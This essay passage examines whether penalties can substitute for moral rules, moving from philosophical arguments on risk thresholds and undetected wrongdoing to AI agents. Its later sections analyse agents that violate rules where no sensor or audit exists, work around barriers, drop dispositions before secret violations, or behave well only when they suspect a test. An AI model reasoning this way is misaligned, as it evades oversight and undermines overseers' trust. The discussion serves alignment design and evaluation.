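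An absolutist could reply that the rule applies to each shot separately. Jackson and Smith then suppose that the bystander can hit both skiers with a single bullet. The rule forbids this shot because it is one act with a 7.84 percent risk, yet it allows two separate shots with the same effect.

A finite penalty avoids the contradiction. Suppose killing an innocent skier counts as heavily as losing 200 lives. Each shot saves ten lives, so the threshold is again 10/200, or 5 percent. At a 4 percent risk, each shot has an expected penalty of eight lives, for a net gain of two. Both shots together have a net gain of four, whether they use one bullet or two. Expected penalties add up, so combining two acceptable acts can't make them unacceptable unless one changes the effects of the other.

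### Huemer's version

Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) extends the argument to any view that gives one consideration infinite weight over another, whether it concerns goods or prohibitions. For example, if a great work of art outweighs any amount of poverty relief, a donor faces the same three choices about an art student who might produce one.

Huemer's main case is criminal trials, because few people doubt that it is wrong to punish someone known to be innocent. A court that demanded certainty would convict no one. Suppose the threshold is a 10 percent chance of innocence, and the court is a thousand times more careful, convicting only when the chance is at most 1 in 10,000. In a million convictions at that limit, it would still punish about 100 innocent people. If the threshold applies to the whole series of convictions, it rules out almost any criminal justice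 system in a large country.

The alternative is to keep a running total of the risk and stop when it reaches the threshold. Huemer objects that the standard of proof in one trial would then depend on earlier trials. A jury that had convicted someone with a 4 percent chance of innocence might need 99 percent certainty in its next case, while a new jury would need only 95 percent. It is also unclear whether one jury should count the risks that other juries have taken.

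If someone runs a thousand robots and totals each one's risk separately, the whole fleet can take a thousand times the intended risk. If the robots share one total, a robot may have to stop because of what the others did earlier. A designer might accept that, since a fixed budget for violations works in much the same way. It is harder for an absolutist to accept, because the same act could be right or wrong depending on whether other robots had already used up the budget.

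### Replies from defenders of thresholds

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) gave the first reply, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*. They base the prohibition on what each individual is entitled to object to, so the threshold limits the risk to each person rather than the total risk. Each skier has only a 4 percent chance of being wrongly shot, so the bystander may shoot both, with any number of bullets.

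The problem returns when several acts endanger the same person. Huemer also shows that a limit per person can favor far worse acts. Suppose the limit is 10 percent and a soldier in a just war can end the war in one of three ways, each of which would save many times more people than it would kill.

| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
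| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.1 | Forbidden |
| Bomb a building with 500 people, who are either all civilians or all soldiers | 10% | 50 | Permitted |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million civilians | 10% | 1,000,000 | Permitted |

This is a serious defect because an optimizing agent could satisfy the limit by choosing its victims at random. A limit per person can still help share risk fairly, but the designer also needs a penalty that grows with the number of people harmed.

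Another common objection to thresholds is that any particular number is arbitrary. Tarsney derives one from a principle called stochastic dominance, which rejects an option if another is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. In his example, someone has tickets to a big game but, with probability q, has promised to help a friend paint a house. Keeping a promise ranks above every other outcome, and breaking one ranks below every other outcome. If there was no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. The outcome is therefore worth at least 20 with probability q for painting and 1 − q for the game, so painting dominates once q reaches 50 percent.

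Tarsney accepts that a 50 percent threshold is far too lax for a judge who may be punishing an innocent person, and presents it as a minimum that other principles could make stricter. The threshold is even less useful to a designer who only subtracts penalties. If painting is worth 5 whether or not there was a promise, any doubt about the promise leaves some chance that the game is better, so painting dominates only when the promise is certain.

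For the two skiers, Tarsney proposes judging each choice separately. He counts firing a single bullet as two choices if the bystander could also have shot the skiers one at a time. If the bystander can only hit both or neither, there is one choice, and the rule forbids shooting. He concedes that this is very counterintuitive. Judging choices separately would also leave a designer with no control over the total risk. A robot that makes 1,000 choices, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a violation, has a 63 percent chance of at least one violation.

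Other defenders keep absolute priority but ignore very small chances. Chad Lee-Stronach takes this approach in *Moral priorities under risk* (2018), and Barrington, in *Deontological decision theory* (2022), also thinks it lets absolutists give enough guidance under risk. This approach would let the robot make its slow delivery. But an agent that ignores every chance below one in a million can divide a plan with a 1 percent risk into 20,000 steps, each with a risk of one in two million, and ignore them all. To prevent this, the designer would have to apply the cutoff to whole plans, which again raises the question of where one plan ends and the next begins.

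An absolutist can also forbid only intentional harm, on the grounds that people know their own intentions even when they can't know the results. Huemer replies that a judge who intends to punish a particular defendant may still not know whether that defendant is innocent. This approach works better for programs, because a designer can define a forbidden act by the command the program sends. The program can check with certainty whether it is about to send the command to open a valve, so v is either 0 or 1 and an absolute ban causes no paralysis. A ban on injuring someone can't be defined this way, because no such command corresponds to that act.

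### Choosing the number

For a designer, the most useful reply is to limit the gains instead of making the penalty infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which saving lives is worth at most 100, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person carries a penalty of 1,000. The agent then never knowingly kills an innocent person, whatever the benefit, but it may accept up to a 10 percent risk of killing one to save enough lives. The formula is again F = g/r, with g as the upper limit on gains. This firmly prohibits known violations, as the absolutist wants, with a number the designer can set.

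The limit on gains can make the agent choose a certain benefit over a very likely and far larger one. If saving 1,000 lives is worth 99 and no number of lives is worth more than 100, the agent prefers saving 1,000 for certain to a 98 percent chance of saving a billion. Huemer would drop the limit and let a large enough benefit outweigh any prohibition. Then no finite penalty would rule out a known violation for every possible gain. The question of whether to limit gains rarely arises for most trained programs, because their designers already keep rewards within a fixed range.

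The designer still has to choose r, and should start from the total number of violations they would accept. Suppose a robot makes a million uncertain decisions a year, none of them worth more than 10, and the designer accepts an average of one injury every ten years. If every decision carried the maximum risk, that risk could be at most one in 10 million, so the penalty has to be 10/0.0000001, or 100 million. If the robot underestimates every risk by a factor of ten, the penalty has to be 1 billion.

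If the penalty is 100 million, misjudging a risk by one in a million changes the expected penalty by 100, which is ten times the value of the robot's best delivery. Errors that small would determine most of what the robot does, so the designer would gain more by improving its ability to recognize people than by raising the penalty again.

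## Whether penalties can take the place of moral rules

Even if the designer chooses the right penalty and the robot recognizes people almost perfectly, the robot stays off the walkway only because crossing would lower its score. People usually expect more of a moral rule, which applies even when nobody is watching. Philosophers since Plato have argued about whether fear of punishment can produce the same conduct.

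### The argument from undetected violations

The case against relying on penalties takes four steps.

1. The agent avoids a wrong only because of the penalty, so it violates whenever the gain it expects exceeds the penalty it expects.
2. On some occasions, the agent would gain from a violation and believes that nobody can detect it.
3. On those occasions, the penalty it expects is zero, because zero times any finite penalty is zero.
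4. The agent therefore violates on those occasions, however large the penalty.

The argument is valid, but agents are rarely certain that nobody can detect them. When the chance of detection is tiny, the smallest penalty that would deter an agent is huge but finite, so a larger penalty still prevents some violations.

Defenders of penalties can deny that agents care only about penalties (premise 1) or that agents can count on escaping detection (premise 2). They can also accept the conclusion but argue that a few undetected violations do little harm.

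### Gyges, the Foole and the sensible knave

In Plato's *The Republic*, a character named Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon claims that a just man with such a ring would behave exactly like an unjust one, so people are just only because they have to be. This is premise 1 applied to everyone. Glaucon presents it as obvious, but it is a guess, because nobody has such a ring to test it with.

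Glaucon then imagines a just man whom everyone believes to be unjust, and an unjust man whom everyone believes to be just. Since only the just man is punished, a larger penalty makes justice even less attractive. Anyone who stays just under these conditions must value justice for its own sake. Socrates spends much of the rest of *The Republic* trying to show that such a person is still better off.

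More than a century before Bentham, Thomas Hobbes stated the basic inequality in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). He argues that people will keep their agreements only if some power threatens a punishment "greater than the benefit they expect" from breaking them. He then answers the Foole, a character who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him.

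Hobbes disputes premise 2. He argues that nobody can survive without allies, and that allies will not knowingly keep someone who thinks cheating them is reasonable. A cheat survives only through other people's mistakes, which nobody can count on, so cheating is unwise even when it happens to succeed.

If an agent gains 100 from a breach but loses 1 million if all its allies abandon it, the breach is foolish unless the chance of discovery is below 1 in 10,000. Profitable breaches are therefore rare but still possible. Hobbes also assumes that breaking an agreement reveals the Foole's opinion of agreements, which is not true of a secret breach. His reply also does not apply to an agent strong enough to do without allies.

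Repeated dealings deter in the same way on a smaller scale. Suppose a customer is worth 50 a year to a factory and would leave for good after discovering a fraud. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, the lost business is worth 50 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 450. A fraud that gains 100 then doesn't pay if the chance of discovery is above 22 percent, even without a fine. With a discount factor of 0.99, the lost business is worth 4,950 and the threshold falls to about 2 percent. But this loss also disappears when the chance of discovery is zero, or when the factory knows that the customer is about to leave anyway.

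Hobbes thought that someone who refrains from wrongs out of fear may be guiltless but remains unjust, because their will still follows their own advantage.

In the conclusion of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume describes a more careful cheat than Hobbes's Foole. This "sensible knave" accepts that honesty is usually the best policy and generally follows it, but "takes advantage of all the exceptions". Hume admits that it is hard to find an answer that would convince the knave.

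Hume has two answers for everyone else. In the first, he denies premise 1 on the grounds that honest people value their peace of mind and dislike treachery too much for any profit to outweigh it. This dislike works like M, the cost that parents at the Haifa day-care centers attached to breaking the rule itself. An agent with such a motive complies when pF + M > g, so if M is larger than g, it complies even when nobody can catch it. If M is only 500, a gain of 1,000 will still tempt an agent that can't be caught. Hume claims that an honest person's M is larger than any gain, which is a stronger claim than that most people feel some guilt.

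The second answer is that knaves misjudge the exceptions. They plan to cheat in moderation, meet a tempting opportunity, go too far and permanently lose their reputation. Suppose a knave cheats only when the chance of discovery seems to be 1 in 1,000, but it is really 1 in 50. Over 100 such acts, the knave expects the chance of being discovered at least once to be 10 percent, but it is really 87 percent. This gives overconfident knaves a good reason to stop, but a knave who estimates risks well can keep cheating.

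### Holmes's bad man and Hart's reply

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *The Path of the Law* (1897), advised law students to look at the law as a bad man would, caring only about what the courts will do to him. In this view, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make someone suffer for certain conduct. A duty to keep a contract means only that whoever breaks it must pay damages. The bad man sees no real difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount, so to him a fine makes an act more expensive without forbidding it.

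Holmes meant this as a way to study law clearly. He thought legal practice tends to make people better citizens, and he didn't recommend the bad man as a model. But the bad man is the agent that premise 1 describes.

H. L. A. Hart, in "Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), objects to the view that a duty is only a prediction of punishment. If a gunman demands money, the victim is obliged to hand it over but has no obligation to do so. A man who has bribed the police still has a duty to report for military service, even if he has no chance of being punished. If his duty were only a prediction, the bribe would have ended it. A violation also gives officials a reason to punish, which a prediction alone can't supply.

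Hart uses the term "internal point of view" for the attitude of someone who accepts a rule. An outside observer of traffic can learn that cars usually stop at a red light. A driver who accepts the rule treats the light as a reason to stop, even when the street is empty.

This doesn't refute Glaucon, whose claim is about what people would do with the ring. People can still have a duty even if bribes lead them all to neglect it. Accepting a rule also doesn't always involve conscience. As the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro points out in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, Hart allows people to accept rules out of habit, tradition or long-term self-interest, and judges may apply the law just to collect their pay. Whether such people would keep to the rule when it no longer benefited them depends on why they accepted it.

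### Agents that gain by being trustworthy

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tries to show that self-interest can lead an agent to keep its word even when it could gain by cheating. He compares a straightforward maximizer, which always does what benefits it most, with a constrained maximizer, which keeps fair agreements with others like itself even when it would gain more by breaking one. Constrained maximizers do better if there are enough of them and they can usually recognize one another, because others will make agreements with them.

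Suppose each side gets 10 if both keep an agreement, and an agent that cheats a constrained partner gets 15 while the partner loses 5. Two straightforward maximizers never reach an agreement and get nothing. Half of the population is constrained, and two constrained agents recognize each other 80 percent of the time.

| How often constrained agents trust a cheat by mistake | Average for a constrained agent | Average for a straightforward agent |
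|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 2.75 | 3.75 |

If only one agent in ten is constrained, cheating becomes the better disposition once these mistakes exceed about 13 percent. Gauthier's argument therefore works best among agents that are bad at pretending and need one another's cooperation.

Derek Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies that a disposition can be useful to have and still irrational to act on. He imagines two people stranded on an island, one of whom tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The second person protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then the first, in a lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless the second hands over a coconut. Ignoring this threat would kill the second person, however useful the disposition had been until then. Parfit also argues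 that being trustworthy is useful mainly during negotiations. Once the other side has done its part, someone who could break a promise quickly and secretly would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break it.

Parfit's objection is convincing as an account of rational action, but a designer mainly needs to know what the agent will do. Premise 1 is false of a program with a fixed disposition to keep agreements, even if a philosopher would call some of its acts irrational. The objection becomes a practical problem when an agent can change its own dispositions, because the agent could then drop this one before each secret violation.

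### How much compliance comes from fear

Researchers can partly test Glaucon's claim about people by studying how much the risk of punishment affects them. *Understanding the Force of Law* (Tyler, 2016) reports two surveys of how often people broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. The figures show how strongly each factor predicted compliance after controlling for the others.

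| Factor | Chicago, late 1980s | United States, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the act is wrong | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Feeling of obligation to obey the law | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Disapproval from other people | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Risk of punishment | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The effects of disapproval and punishment were small enough to be due to chance. This is evidence against premise 1 as a claim about everyone, but people reported their own conduct, and they may call an act wrong partly because the law has long punished it. The surveys also describe typical respondents and mostly minor offenses, while a few people can greatly affect the rate of serious crime. Robbery rose sharply when Denmark lost its police in 1944, so fear had apparently been restraining some people.

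The legal scholar Frederick Schauer draws a different conclusion from this research. He counts people as obeying the law only if they act because it is the law, so someone who avoids theft for moral reasons doesn't qualify. In *Do People Obey the Law?* (Schauer, 2014), he agrees that people are less inclined to obey authority than many assume. Tyler's broader measure is more useful for judging whether penalties are necessary, because a person who wouldn't steal anyway needs no threat. Schauer's distinction matters for rules that conscience doesn't already support, such as parking restrictions. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Puzzled*, Lucas Miotto goes further than Tyler and denies that threats are even part of why most citizens comply with most laws most of the time.

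Laws can also influence people without frightening them. *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes a lecture in which Richard McAdams argues that laws help people coordinate and show them what others believe. A heavy fine, for example, can show people that others condemn an act.

Another defense of penalties is that a legal system doesn't need perfect compliance. Hart adds that in a simple society without officials, people who obey only from fear must be a minority, or they would have too few others to fear. Similarly, when inspectors have limited time, penalties are much more effective if most agents would comply without them. Suppose 1,000 factories would each gain 100 by dumping, the fine is 500, and inspectors can catch at most 50 of them. If 900 comply out of conscience, each of the other 100 faces at least a 50 percent chance of a fine, so dumping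 doesn't pay. If none comply out of conscience and all 1,000 dump, the chance is 5 percent and dumping pays for everyone.

This defense is weaker when a single violation could be disastrous. It is also weaker when the agents are copies of one program, because an opportunity that tempts one copy will tempt the others.

### Alternatives to a larger penalty

For an agent that expects no detection, the designer can take away the choice, reduce g or increase M.

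A designer can take away the choice by putting a gate across the walkway or removing a program's command to open a valve. This works without detecting violations, but the designer must know every route to the forbidden result. It can also block useful actions, such as opening the valve in a flood. The agent still has a reason to get past the barrier. If a robot would make 1,000 crossings worth 100 each, it gains from finding any way around the gate that takes less than 100,000 from its reward.

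To reduce the gain, a town could collect the factory's waste for free. Dumping would then save nothing, and even a slight inconvenience would prevent it. This differs from disgorgement, which takes back the gain only from violators whom the enforcer catches. But free collection costs the town 100 per load and may encourage the factory to produce more waste. A designer could also stop rewarding the robot for early deliveries, so that it gained nothing from a short cut. But if finishing early lets the robot fit in more deliveries, it still gains from the short cut. A designer can remove only the gains they know about, and a good optimizer may find others.

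To increase M, the designer has to change what the agent values. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. *Law-Following AI 1*, which introduces the idea, describes an AI system that is motivated to obey the law whether or not the person it works for wants it to. This approach doesn't depend on catching agents that break the law, unlike the proposal to fine them through corporations of their own. The agent still has to interpret the law correctly, and would have no reason to avoid wrongs that the law permits. Governments also enforce some bad laws, as Holmes observed.

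The greatest difficulty is confirming that the agent has the intended values, because an agent that cares about the rule behaves the same as one that cares only about the penalty whenever detection is likely.

### Penalties in training and penalties in deliberation

A penalty can shape a person's character or only make an action less attractive. A parent who scolds a child for stealing hopes to influence the adult the child becomes, while a driver who reads a parking sign compares the fine with the price of a garage. The argument from undetected violations applies directly to the driver, but it applies to the child only if the child has learned nothing from scolding except to avoid it.

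The warehouse robot's penalty works like the scolding. After training, the robot may stay off the walkway even if someone removes the floor sensor. The purchasing assistants' fine works like the parking sign. An assistant can change its choice as soon as it believes that audits never happen.

Training penalties don't determine exactly what the agent learns, however. Suppose that in training a crossing always gains 100, a sensor detects every crossing, and the penalty is 1,000. At least three policies would earn the same return.

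| Policy | Sensor present, gain of 100 | No sensor, gain of 100 | Sensor present, gain of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cross | Stays off | Stays off | Stays off |
| Cross only where there is no sensor | Stays off | Crosses | Stays off |
| Cross when the gain exceeds the expected penalty | Stays off | Crosses | Crosses |

Training covers only the first column, so the reward can't favor the first policy over the other two. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because none of the three policies incurs it. If some of the training floor has no sensor, the reward favors the other two policies, since each undetected crossing there adds 100. Complete detection during training therefore matters more to what an agent learns than a very large penalty does. The robot may also stop avoiding the walkway if it keeps learning after it moves to a warehouse without sensors, because it may eventually try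 crossing and discover that crossing increases its reward.

Developers can also train a model on the reasons for a rule, which may help it apply the rule in situations that training didn't cover. Anthropic uses a constitution, published in January 2026, to train its general-access Claude models. The document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but it sets firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. It generally puts safety first, including not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. The firm rules and the oversight give some protection if the explanations fail to produce the intended values.

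The obvious way to check an agent's values is Glaucon's experiment, in which the agent believes that nobody is watching. But a capable agent may suspect a test, and a very large penalty can then hide the flaw that the test is meant to find. If the agent puts the chance of a test at 1 percent and would gain 100 from a violation, a penalty of 20,000 gives it an expected loss of 200, so it complies whatever its values are. With a penalty of 5,000, the expected loss is only 50, so an agent restrained only by the penalty commits the violation.
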